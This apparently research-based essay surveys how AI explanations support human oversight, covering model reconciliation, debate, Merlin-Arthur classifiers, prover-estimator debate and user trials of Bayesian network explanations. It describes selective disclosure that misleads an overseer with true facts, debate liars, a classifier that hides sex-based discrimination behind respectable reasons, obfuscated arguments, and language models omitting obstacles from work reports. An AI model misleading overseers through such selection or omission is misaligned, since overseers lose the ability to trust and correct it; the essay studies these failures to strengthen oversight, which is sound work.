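An overseer may know all the relevant facts and still not see why the conclusion follows. If the three facts about D are scattered through a chart of 60 entries, a tired surgeon may have read them all without connecting them. Model reconciliation would then return an empty explanation, because nothing in the surgeon's model needs correcting. The method assumes that people can work out the best plan as well as the computer can. In the disaster study, the commanders asked for an explanation about a third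 of the time even when the robot's plan was already the best one on their own map. The scoring encouraged caution, which may account for some of these requests, but the effort of finding the best route on a map may also have contributed.

The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues calls the remedy inference reconciliation, and describes methods that answer different questions:

- If the user asks why a plan includes some action, the program can trace how that action makes later ones possible, up to the goal.
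- If the user asks why the robot didn't do something else, the program can find a plan that includes the user's suggestion and show that it is worse.
- If the user asks why a task is impossible, the program can look for a simpler version of the task that is still impossible.

The third method works because removing restrictions can only make a task easier. Suppose a van can't deliver 40 parcels by noon. The program might ignore the parcels' sizes, the traffic and all but two of the addresses, and show that those two are too far apart to reach in time. The overseer can check that with one calculation, and if the easier task is impossible, the full task is too. This method can't prove that a plan is the best one, because ignoring traffic might change which route is fastest.

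Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, give a general framework for such methods. In this framework, a program applies a series of simplifying changes to the system's model and explains the decision using the simplified version. They show that many earlier methods are special cases of the framework.

### Language models that work out the gap in conversation

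A person's question often reveals what they believe. Someone who asks a robot "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently thinks that there is a cup, that the robot can see it and that the robot knows how to grasp it. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use this in a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. A language model extracts the object and the action from the question, then checks them against the robot's own records:

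1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it perform the action after all?
3. Has it detected the object in the room?
4. Is some requirement unmet, or has it never learned the action?

The robot gives the first mismatch as its explanation, so it doesn't need a full model of the user. The user can also object, for instance by saying that the microwave is open, and the robot then updates its record. This matters for oversight because ordinary model reconciliation changes only the human's beliefs, as if the machine were always right. But the robot accepts the correction even if the user is wrong.

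The researchers ran 40 test conversations three times each. The explanations were correct every time when the robot hadn't detected an object, and 79 per cent of the time when a requirement was unmet. Many of the errors came from the robot's labels. It had stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a short dictionary raised the accuracy to 92 per cent. These figures average the ratings of one of the researchers and the language model that wrote the explanations. No users took part.

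An overseer's question won't always reveal the gap in their knowledge. The surgeon, the pharmacist and the anaesthetist might all ask "Why can't we operate?", and that question wouldn't show that the anaesthetist has a false belief about D. To find out, a system would have to ask a question back, such as "Do you know that the patient is taking D?"

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for explanations that work more like teaching. In agentic interpretability, a language model helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. As they talk, the model works out what the person knows and finds confusing, and uses this to improve the person's understanding of the model. It may also volunteer clarifications.

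The proposal relies on the model's cooperation, so Kim and colleagues accept that it may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model. They also accept that methods that inspect the model's internals may be better for high-stakes uses. They suggest combining the two by having researchers change parts of the model while it explains what is happening, and then compare its explanation with the changes they made. Evaluation is also difficult because each person's replies change the explanation. A conversation doesn't produce a short explanation that a second overseer could check, so they recommend that the model write a summary at the end.

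### Concepts the overseer has no word for

Sometimes an explanation needs a concept that people don't have. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays like a grandmaster. They could detect these ideas with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's strong play. An explanation in ordinary chess terms might therefore leave out much of what determines the move.

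Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people such concepts. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and plays far better than any person. The researchers found and selected concepts as follows:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move.
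2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered. They looked for a simple pattern of internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line, and treated this pattern as a candidate concept.
3. They tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept could learn it from example positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
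4. They removed another 27.1 per cent of the rest because the patterns weren't distinctive enough of AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

The third step resembles Bayesian teaching, with a weaker chess program as the simulated learner.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

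| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The published counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests, though it still points to an improvement.

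The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also suggest that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves, although they think this is less likely with players this strong.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king. This let AlphaZero sacrifice its queen later for a long-term advantage. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. A player who has learned the concept may be able to predict AlphaZero's move without being able to explain it to anyone else.

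Kim and colleagues discuss giving such concepts new words. Researchers can add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train the word to represent one of the model's own concepts, such as what the model counts as a "good" answer. An explanation could then use one word where the grandmasters needed a set of puzzles. The overseer would first have to learn the word, probably from examples like those puzzles.

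## When the party choosing what to show may mislead

A program that can predict which facts will convince an overseer can also get a wrong conclusion approved, even if every fact it shows is true.

Suppose a loan file contains ten facts about an applicant, each either good or bad. A good fact is twice as common among applicants who repay as among those who default, and a bad fact is twice as common among those who default. Within each group, the facts are independent. Half of all applicants repay, so the prior odds of repayment are 1 to 1. This applicant has three good facts and seven bad ones. Each good fact doubles the odds and each bad one halves them, which leaves odds of 1 to 16, or a 6 per cent chance of repayment.

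The loan officer reads only a three-line summary of the file. The summary comes from a broker who earns a commission on every approved loan, and the broker's program has picked the three good facts. The officer doubles the odds of repayment three times and arrives at 8 to 1, or an 89 per cent chance.

That would be correct for three facts drawn at random, but this program could find three good facts in most files. Of the applicants who repay, 99.7 per cent have at least three good facts among the ten, but so do 70 per cent of those who default. The summary therefore multiplies the odds of repayment by only 1.42, and the officer should put the chance at 59 per cent. To work this out, the officer must know how the program picks its facts and how many it chooses from.

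### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a buyer who knows what a seller could have disclosed can learn from what the seller leaves out. In their models, the seller knows the product's quality and can prove any true claim about it, but doesn't have to disclose everything.

The loan file works the same way if we drop the three-line limit and let the broker show any number of true facts. A broker whose client has ten good facts shows all ten, so an officer who sees only nine knows the tenth is bad. A broker with nine good facts then shows all nine, because showing eight would make the officer assume that two were bad. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on. The officer treats every missing fact as bad and is always right, so for this applicant, who has three good facts, the officer reaches the correct answer of 6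 per cent.

This works only if the officer knows that the file holds ten facts and that the broker has them all and can show them at no cost. An officer who thought there were five facts would count three good and two bad, and put the chance of repayment at 67 per cent. An officer who never thought about missing facts would stay at 89 per cent.

An overseer may also know what kind of fact is missing but not whether it exists. Suppose 70 per cent of applicants' files include a reference from a previous lender, and half of these references are bad. If a broker hides the bad ones, the overseer sees no reference for 65 per cent of applicants, made up of 35 per cent who have a bad one and 30 per cent who have none. Only 54 per cent of the applicants with no visible reference have a bad one, so an applicant with a bad reference looks better if the broker hides it.

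A limit on length makes omissions even less informative. If a summary can have only three lines, an applicant with three good facts and one with ten get equally good summaries. Even an officer who fully understands the broker's motives can't get closer to the truth than 59 per cent. Minimal explanations are short by design, so an overseer who asks for one can no longer treat every omission as bad news.

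Language models that report on their own work can also leave out important facts. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

If a model summarises a folder of loan papers without mentioning that it couldn't open the payslips, the loan officer has no reason to suspect a gap. The omission misleads the officer whether or not the model intends it to. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions. One simple instruction would be to end every report with a list of whatever the model couldn't open or finish, or "none". Leaving out an obstacle would then require a false statement,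 which the overseer could check.

### Two players with opposite aims

An overseer who can't tell what is missing can ask someone with the opposite interest. Suppose a second program, whose owner gains when the bank refuses a loan, reads the same file. If each side may show three facts, the facts cancel out and the officer is back at 50 per cent, which is better than 89 but far from 6. If each side may show four, the broker's program has only three good facts to show. An officer who knows that the file holds ten can then work out that the other seven are bad.

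Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tested a contest like this on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from a few bright pixels chosen at random. The game went as follows:

1. Two players saw the whole picture, while the judge saw nothing.
2. One player named the true digit and the other a false one.
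3. They took turns to reveal one bright pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them.
4. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

Both players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The liar could try all nine false digits for each picture and won if any of them fooled the judge. In a version that was easier for the liar, it didn't have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess was wrong. The table shows how often the judge reached the true digit.

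| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did far better than with random pixels, even though the liar chose half of the pixels shown. If the picture shows a 3 and the liar calls it a 7, the honest player can reveal ink at the bottom left, where a 7 has none. The liar can add pixels that fit a 7 but can't hide that ink. Requiring the liar to commit to one label helps because the honest player then has only one lie to refute. If the liar can switch labels, the pixels that rule out a 7 may still leave a 5 possible.

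Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. To refute this, the honest player would have to show an empty spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules allowed players to show only bright pixels. An opponent can correct a misleading selection only if the rules also let it show what is absent.

Later experiments with text had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that one or two rounds of debate between people had not significantly improved judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions, so it tested debates in which debaters quoted evidence from the text and the judge could respond between turns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when the judge is a weaker language model with the same information as the debaters, debate is not significantly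 better than asking the judge directly. Debate may therefore help mainly when the debaters have seen something the judge hasn't, as with the loan file.

Debate is well suited to claims that a set of inputs is sufficient, because an opponent can refute such a claim with a single counterexample that the overseer can easily check.

Irving and colleagues show that a two-step debate between perfect players can settle any question in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that includes the search for a smallest sufficient set. A real opponent may miss a counterexample, so the officer can't be sure there is none just because the opponent didn't find one.

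### A classifier that resists deception

The judge in the pixel game was fixed in advance. If the judge instead trains together with the party that selects the evidence, the two can develop a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. A selector shows one part of each picture, and a classifier names the class from that part alone. If the selector always shows sea for a boat and sky for an island, the classifier can be right every time. The overseer then sees a patch of sea given as the reason for "boat", although sea is no evidence of a boat.

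To prevent this, the researchers add a second selector, Morgana, that tries to deceive the classifier, Arthur. They call the helpful selector Merlin. Like Merlin, Morgana can show only real parts of the picture, and Arthur doesn't know which of the two sent a part. If Arthur has learned the code, Morgana can show the sky from a picture of a boat and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur is also allowed to answer "don't know" and learns to do so for sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat itself.

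The theorem turns two measurable error rates into a guarantee about Merlin's selections. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's selection, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong one. Both are for whichever class has the higher rate. To measure the precision of a selected part, or feature, we find all the pictures that contain it and take the share that belong to the same class as the original picture. In the example, sea has a precision of 50 per cent. The theorem states that Merlin's average precision is at least

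1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s / B), where k = κ / α

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. If the classes are equal, k = 1, ε_c is 5 per cent and ε_s is 2 per cent, the average precision is at least 93 per cent. On average, the selections then carry at least 0.63 of the 1 bit needed to tell the classes apart.

In pictures that contain the kind of feature Merlin uses, the number α measures how often Morgana succeeds with that kind of feature, relative to Merlin. If Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often, k rises to 10 and the guarantee falls to 78 per cent. A weak deceiver makes a classifier look more trustworthy than it is, so a company that supplied its own Morgana would have an incentive to supply a weak one. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors supply their own Morgana, which would have to be as capable as the company's Merlin.

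The other number, κ, covers an odd kind of dataset. Imagine two classes of seven pictures each:

- The first class has six pictures with a different single fruit in each, and one picture with six different fish.
- The second has six pictures with one of those fish in each, and one picture with all six fruits.

Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. This works for six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can fool Arthur only with the crowded ones, so both error rates are about 14 per cent. But every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so the precision is 50 per cent, no better than guessing. κ is 6 in this example, and without it the formula would wrongly guarantee a precision of 71 per cent.

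The theorem assumes only two classes and that every case clearly belongs to one of them. The guarantee is useful only if κ is small and α isn't, and nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to discover features like the fruit and fish. They also prove a version that doesn't need κ but assumes a perfect Morgana. This version guarantees that the selections fully determine the class once we set aside a small share of the cases, such as the two crowded pictures.

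One experiment used census data to train a classifier to accept men and reject women. Merlin could show only one fact about each person and was penalised for showing the person's sex. When Arthur didn't have to resist Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so an overseer would have seen a respectable reason for every decision while the discrimination continued. When Arthur had to resist Morgana at least 90 per cent of the time, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45 per cent, close to chance, so the discrimination stopped.

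The researchers had first removed marital status and family relationship from the data, because both are closely linked to sex and Merlin could have used them to signal it. The theorem guarantees that the selected fact is informative, but the overseer still has to decide whether it is a proper reason.

A second experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, either 2 and 4 or 6 and 9. The measured precision was always above the guaranteed minimum, which fits the assumptions about κ and α. The guarantee was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but much weaker for the shortest explanations, which showed only a few.

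### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Some conclusions rest on an argument too long for the overseer to read in full. In a debate, one player can divide the argument into parts and the other can choose the part that looks wrong. They repeat this with the chosen part until the remaining dispute is small enough for the overseer to judge. The method fails if nobody can find the part that contains the mistake.

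A dishonest debater can make an argument that both players know contains a mistake, though neither can locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and gives the example of a very large number N that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that N isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest player who claims that N is prime can divide the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claim that each contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without finding a factor, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The opponent has to guess, and will usually pick a true claim and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Barnes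 reported in 2020.

Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task from finding the mistake to estimating probabilities:

1. The prover divides the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and so for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
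4. The prover divides that subclaim in the same way, and the process repeats. At the last level, a person judges what remains.

The prover gains if it correctly names the direction of an error and loses if it names the wrong one. How much it gains or loses depends on the size of the error.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent, but gives a probability of zero to all ten being true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, it is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. The tenth time it loses 0.9, so a prover who can't locate the mistake can't expect to gain from it.

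Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's reward low on average. The second is that an honest prover can win against any estimator, however powerful, if it can answer all of its own subclaims and its argument is stable. The first guarantee is practical only if the prover divides each claim into very few subclaims, because one factor in the required computation is 64 for two subclaims at a time but more than a billion for ten.

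An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose 100 studies tested a drug and two-thirds found that it works. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most about 4 per cent. A proof in which all 100 steps must hold is far less stable. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two errors occur together, the proof is certain to fail. The protocol rejects true conclusions that have only unstable arguments, along with false ones.

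An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. The theorem also concerns ideal strategies, which models trained this way might not find.

Stability conflicts with brevity, because an error in any one fact can undermine a subset-minimal explanation. For example, forged payslips could undermine the explanation given to the loan officer who hadn't heard of the guarantor.

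## Trials of explanations that name evidence and chains of reasoning

Several groups have tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people. The first such trial, in the early 1990s, tested INSITE, the program that explained ALARM's output. Later trials tested factor arguments and the incremental explanations of Kyrimi and colleagues, which have three levels of increasing detail.

### INSITE and anaesthesia trainees

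Suermondt and Cooper recruited six residents and seven fourth-year medical students who had trained in anaesthesia. Each participant assessed ten cases, each with a short description of an operation and nine monitor readings. For each case, they wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next, consulted ALARM, then wrote down both again. In half the cases, they could also ask INSITE to explain ALARM's conclusions. This gave 65 assessments with access to explanations and 65 without.

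| Case readings in which, after consulting ALARM, the trainee... | Without explanations | With explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 | 0.03 |
| had a larger share of wrong diagnoses than before | 6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| planned more confident actions | 19 | 31 | below 0.05 |
| thought ALARM's model missed the essence of the case | 14 | 24 | 0.10 |
| rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 | not significant |

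The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The results on wrong diagnoses are weaker than they look. Both p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in favour of explanations. Counting differences in either direction doubles the p-values, to about 0.06 and 0.03. The tests also treat the 65 readings on each side as independent, although each trainee contributed five.

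The confidence result comes from an anaesthesiologist who judged whether each trainee's planned actions had become more decisive. The trainees also chose one of four options, from "keep monitoring" to "treat the problem". On that simpler measure, confidence rose in 24 readings with explanations and 20 without, but the difference was not significant.

The trainees' criticism of ALARM may be the most interesting result for oversight. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that the explanations showed the trainees how many possibilities the network left out, even in cases it diagnosed correctly. An overseer who knows what a system leaves out can more easily notice a case it can't handle. But the evidence is weak. Suermondt and Cooper call the difference statistically significant at p = 0.10, but most researchers would not.

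Suermondt and Cooper had also chosen only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, so any improvement meant agreeing with it more. They attribute the improvement to explanations making surprising probabilities believable. If so, explanations might make a wrong probability believable too, which they list as a question for future study.

### Incremental explanations for trauma clinicians

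Kyrimi and colleagues used a similar design with 16 clinicians and ten trauma patients. The clinicians first judged the risk that each patient's blood would fail to clot. They then saw the network's prediction, with an explanation in half the cases, and judged the risk again.

The explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians trusted the prediction (p = 0.82) or how useful they found it for confirming (p = 0.36) or revising (p = 0.81) their assessment. The clinicians planned the same actions as before. Kyrimi and colleagues think this may be because trauma care begins with standard steps, the clinicians were very experienced, and the predictions almost always matched what they expected.

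One of five comparisons between clinicians who saw an explanation and those who saw only the prediction favoured the explanations. Clinicians who saw an explanation gave higher risk assessments for patients who had the clotting disorder (p = 0.048). If explanations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 23 per cent.

For patients without the disorder, the researchers tested whether explanations lowered the assessments and got a p-value of 0.98. If the test was one-sided, as its wording suggests, the assessments probably went up. Explanations would then have made clinicians more worried about both groups rather than better at telling them apart. If the test was two-sided, the assessments for this group hardly differed with and without explanations.

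The study also checked whether the explanations included the facts that clinicians considered important. In 71 per cent of responses, the explanation contained at least half of the facts the clinician had named. The measure did not penalise extra facts, so an explanation that listed every fact would have scored 100 per cent.

The clinicians rated about 65 per cent of the explanations as clear. They liked the first level, which lists the main findings for and against the prediction. They found the third level, which describes how each finding affects the intermediate variables, too wordy. One clinician asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the start but only "partially supporting" later. Another asked whether a lactate of 4.5 would count against the risk and 4.6 for it. Clinicians can't tell from the explanation, because it gives no range within which a finding keeps its role.

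Readers in another study had more trouble with this kind of explanation. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, gave 20 people from various professions a fictional murder case, explained by four methods. Thirteen couldn't reach a conclusion from an earlier version of the incremental explanation, and 11 voted it the most confusing. Eleven said the plain network gave them the most insight, while the most popular explanation method got four votes. That method presents the evidence as competing stories. It may have had an advantage because the murder case came from the paper that introduced it.

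The full report, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also concerns perceived understanding. Butz explains in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (2024), that the study measured whether people said they understood, regardless of whether they did. The researchers chose a murder case partly because medical staff were hard to recruit during the pandemic. The study therefore doesn't show whether doctors would find the same explanations confusing in a subject they know.

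### Factor arguments against two alternatives

Sevilla and colleagues compared factor arguments with incremental explanations and with a description that gave only the evidence and the change in probability. All three came with pictures of the ASIA network. The 25 participants worked in computer science or engineering and came from the researchers' professional network, but they didn't know which method was the researchers' own. The researchers dropped four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each participant saw two of three scenarios and rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

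| | Bare description | Incremental explanation | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how and why the probability changed | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.1 |
| Easy to follow | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Votes for the most helpful explanation | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Factor arguments scored significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding, but they were not significantly easier to follow than the bare description. Most participants voted twice, once for each scenario, so the 41 votes aren't independent, but the lead is large enough that this hardly matters. When asked which combination of methods would help most, participants chose factor arguments together with the bare description in 19 of 36 responses. Some participants found the factor arguments too detailed, while others found the details useful.

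These scores show which explanation people felt they understood. The published explanation of the abnormal X-ray and the negative tuberculosis test greatly overstates the effect of the second test. A reader could rate it 5 out of 5 and still believe something false about the network, and nothing in this study would reveal the mistake.

### Factor arguments for the general public

For *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025), Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín recruited 124 people online, most with little experience of Bayesian networks. After a short introduction and a five-question quiz, each participant saw one prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. In one scenario, evidence that the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and that the medical costs were about $10,000, raised the probability of severe damage to the car from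 12.8 to 55.3 per cent.

Most participants found the prediction clear without an explanation, but agreed that they needed one. After seeing the factor arguments, most agreed that the reasoning was clear and that the explanation helped them understand the prediction and made them trust it more.

Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but their study design can't establish this. They had no comparison group, and they asked different questions before and after the explanation, so we can't subtract one set of ratings from the other. They also told participants in the introduction that the study was about a method for making predictions easier to understand, so some may have felt expected to say it worked.

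The published ratings come from 88 people, after the researchers removed three for poor or AI-generated answers, eight for finishing too quickly and 25 for getting more than one quiz question wrong. These exclusions are reasonable for studying what attentive readers think. But those who failed the quiz may be the members of the public who would find the explanations hardest, and the results provide little evidence about them.

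The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Many participants wanted to know how much each fact had contributed, especially when the facts supported different conclusions. Others noticed that the text and the picture seemed inconsistent. The text described one path as "weakly" raising the probability of severe damage, while the picture showed the probability more than quadrupling because of all the evidence together. Babakov and colleagues suggest showing how the probabilities change at each step.

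### Questions with right answers

*Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences* (Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial, which tested what people could work out from an explanation. The trial randomly assigned 124 people to use a network display with no explanations, with text, with coloured and animated diagrams, or with both text and diagrams. Participants earned 25p for each correct answer.

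One of the networks concerned a skin disease that people might get from visiting a beach or using a sunscreen. The disease was invented so that people could not answer from general knowledge. Knowing that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of the disease by 28 percentage points. Sunscreen use is evidence of a visit to the beach, which adds 32 points, but its direct effect subtracts 4. The explanation describes both paths, starting with the stronger one.

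The table shows how many times higher the odds of a correct answer were with each kind of explanation than without one.

| Question about | Text | Diagrams | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the effect of a finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| findings that alter each other's effects | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| the paths from a finding to the conclusion | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

These are large improvements, but the explanations already contained the answers to the questions. For example, one question was how much the sunscreen raised the probability by way of the beach, and the explanation contained the words "greatly increases". The results still show that people can find and read the information, which the rating studies didn't establish.

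Other questions required participants to apply what they had read about the paths. One asked whether the disease would become more likely if they also learned that the person had eaten a certain brand of ice cream. The story said that this ice cream was sold mainly at the beach, so eating it is evidence of a visit there. None of the explanations significantly improved the answers to such questions, though there were only three questions of this type. Nyberg and colleagues attribute the result to the limited training. Overseers often have to apply explanations in this way, because new facts may arrive after the program has produced its explanation.

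The version without explanations was also weaker than ordinary software for Bayesian networks, which lets users add findings and watch the probabilities change, so the improvement over such software might be smaller. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand for two small networks, and they say the approach scales poorly to large ones.

*HiBRIDGE* (2026) reports a similar gap between preference and performance in a study of a robot that takes part in group conversations. Participants chose explanations organised in levels significantly more often than flat ones (p = 0.014), but neither kind made them better at predicting the robot's decisions. The 27 votes for factor arguments are therefore poor evidence that people who read those arguments could predict the network's conclusion in a new case.

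### What counted as success

The trials differ in what they compared and what they measured.

| Trial | People analysed | Compared with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suermondt and Cooper | 13 | the same people without explanations | diagnoses, planned actions, opinions |
| Kyrimi and colleagues | 16 | the same people with only the prediction | risk assessments, planned actions, trust |
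| Sevilla and colleagues | 21 | two other explanations | ratings and votes |
| Babakov and colleagues | 88 | no separate group | ratings and comments |
| Nyberg and colleagues | 124 | other people without explanations | correct answers about the network |

The two clinical trials came closest to an overseer's work, because the participants judged patients and decided what to do. But in both trials the researchers had removed the cases the system got wrong. Suppose a system is right in 80 per cent of cases. One doctor accepts all its conclusions, while another accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones. In a trial with only correct conclusions, the first doctor would score 100 per cent and the second 95. In ordinary use, the first would be right 80 per cent of the time and the second 88. An explanation that led the second doctor to accept everything would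 therefore count as a success in the trial, even though it would make that doctor's decisions in the hospital less accurate.

None of the other three trials asked people to find a mistake in a network either, but recent studies of language models have done something similar. *Graphionale* (2026) tests whether drawing a model's reasoning as a graph helps people make decisions, and 5 of its 15 questions came with reasoning that led to a wrong answer. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compares how well 125 students, using four different displays, found errors that the researchers had put into some of the solutions to school maths problems. Researchers could do the same with a Bayesian network, as Sevilla suggested.

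### Evidence the explanation left out

Participants in both studies of factor arguments asked why an explanation had left something out. Some who rated the incremental explanations couldn't see why the program had disregarded part of the evidence. In the later study, people asked why medical costs appeared in one path but not another.

In one scenario used by Sevilla and colleagues, a patient has an abnormal chest X-ray but is not breathless, and the probability that the patient does *not* have bronchitis rises from 55.0 to 80.7 per cent. The incremental explanation lists the absence of breathlessness as the only significant finding. A reader may well wonder why the X-ray is missing. According to ASIA's probability tables, the figure would have been 84.7 per cent without the X-ray, so the X-ray counted slightly against the conclusion. The program omitted it because its effect was too small.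 One more line giving this 4-point reduction would have answered the reader's question.

People don't always prefer the shortest chain of reasoning either. Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, point out that explanation methods commonly assume shorter causal chains are better without checking this with users. In the questionnaire reported in *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, people judging explanations of what would have changed an outcome preferred those that named a cause someone could act on, even when it was further from the outcome. For a breathless smoker, "you would breathe more easily if you didn't smoke" needs a longer chain than "you would breathe more easily without bronchitis", but it names something the patient can change.

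## Explanation length and whether overseers catch errors

A loan officer who reads a four-line explanation instead of a forty-line one saves time, but may not catch any more of the program's mistakes. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting and overriding its errors, and working with it so that the two together do better than either alone. Most experiments on explanation length have measured only whether people can follow the explanations. In experiments where the system gave some wrong answers, explanations often made people worse at spotting those errors.

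### How much time each line takes

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used almost the same design to measure, in seconds, how much extra time people needed when explanations were longer. Online participants checked a program's recommendations of food or medicine for fictional aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The explanation was a list of rules, such as "weekend and windy: fruit and grains". Some explanations also defined new concepts, such as "windy" to mean "checking the news or coughing".

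The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. Some of the smaller effects are not statistically significant.

| Change to the explanation | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more repetition of the inputs | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
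| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

Adding a new concept to an explanation always slowed people down more than adding a new line. People were also faster when the rules spelled out "checking the news or coughing" each time than when they had to look up "windy". A program that shortens its explanations by inventing terms may therefore slow its readers down. But every question came with a new alien and a new explanation, so nobody could learn a term and reuse it, as an overseer who works with the same system every day could.

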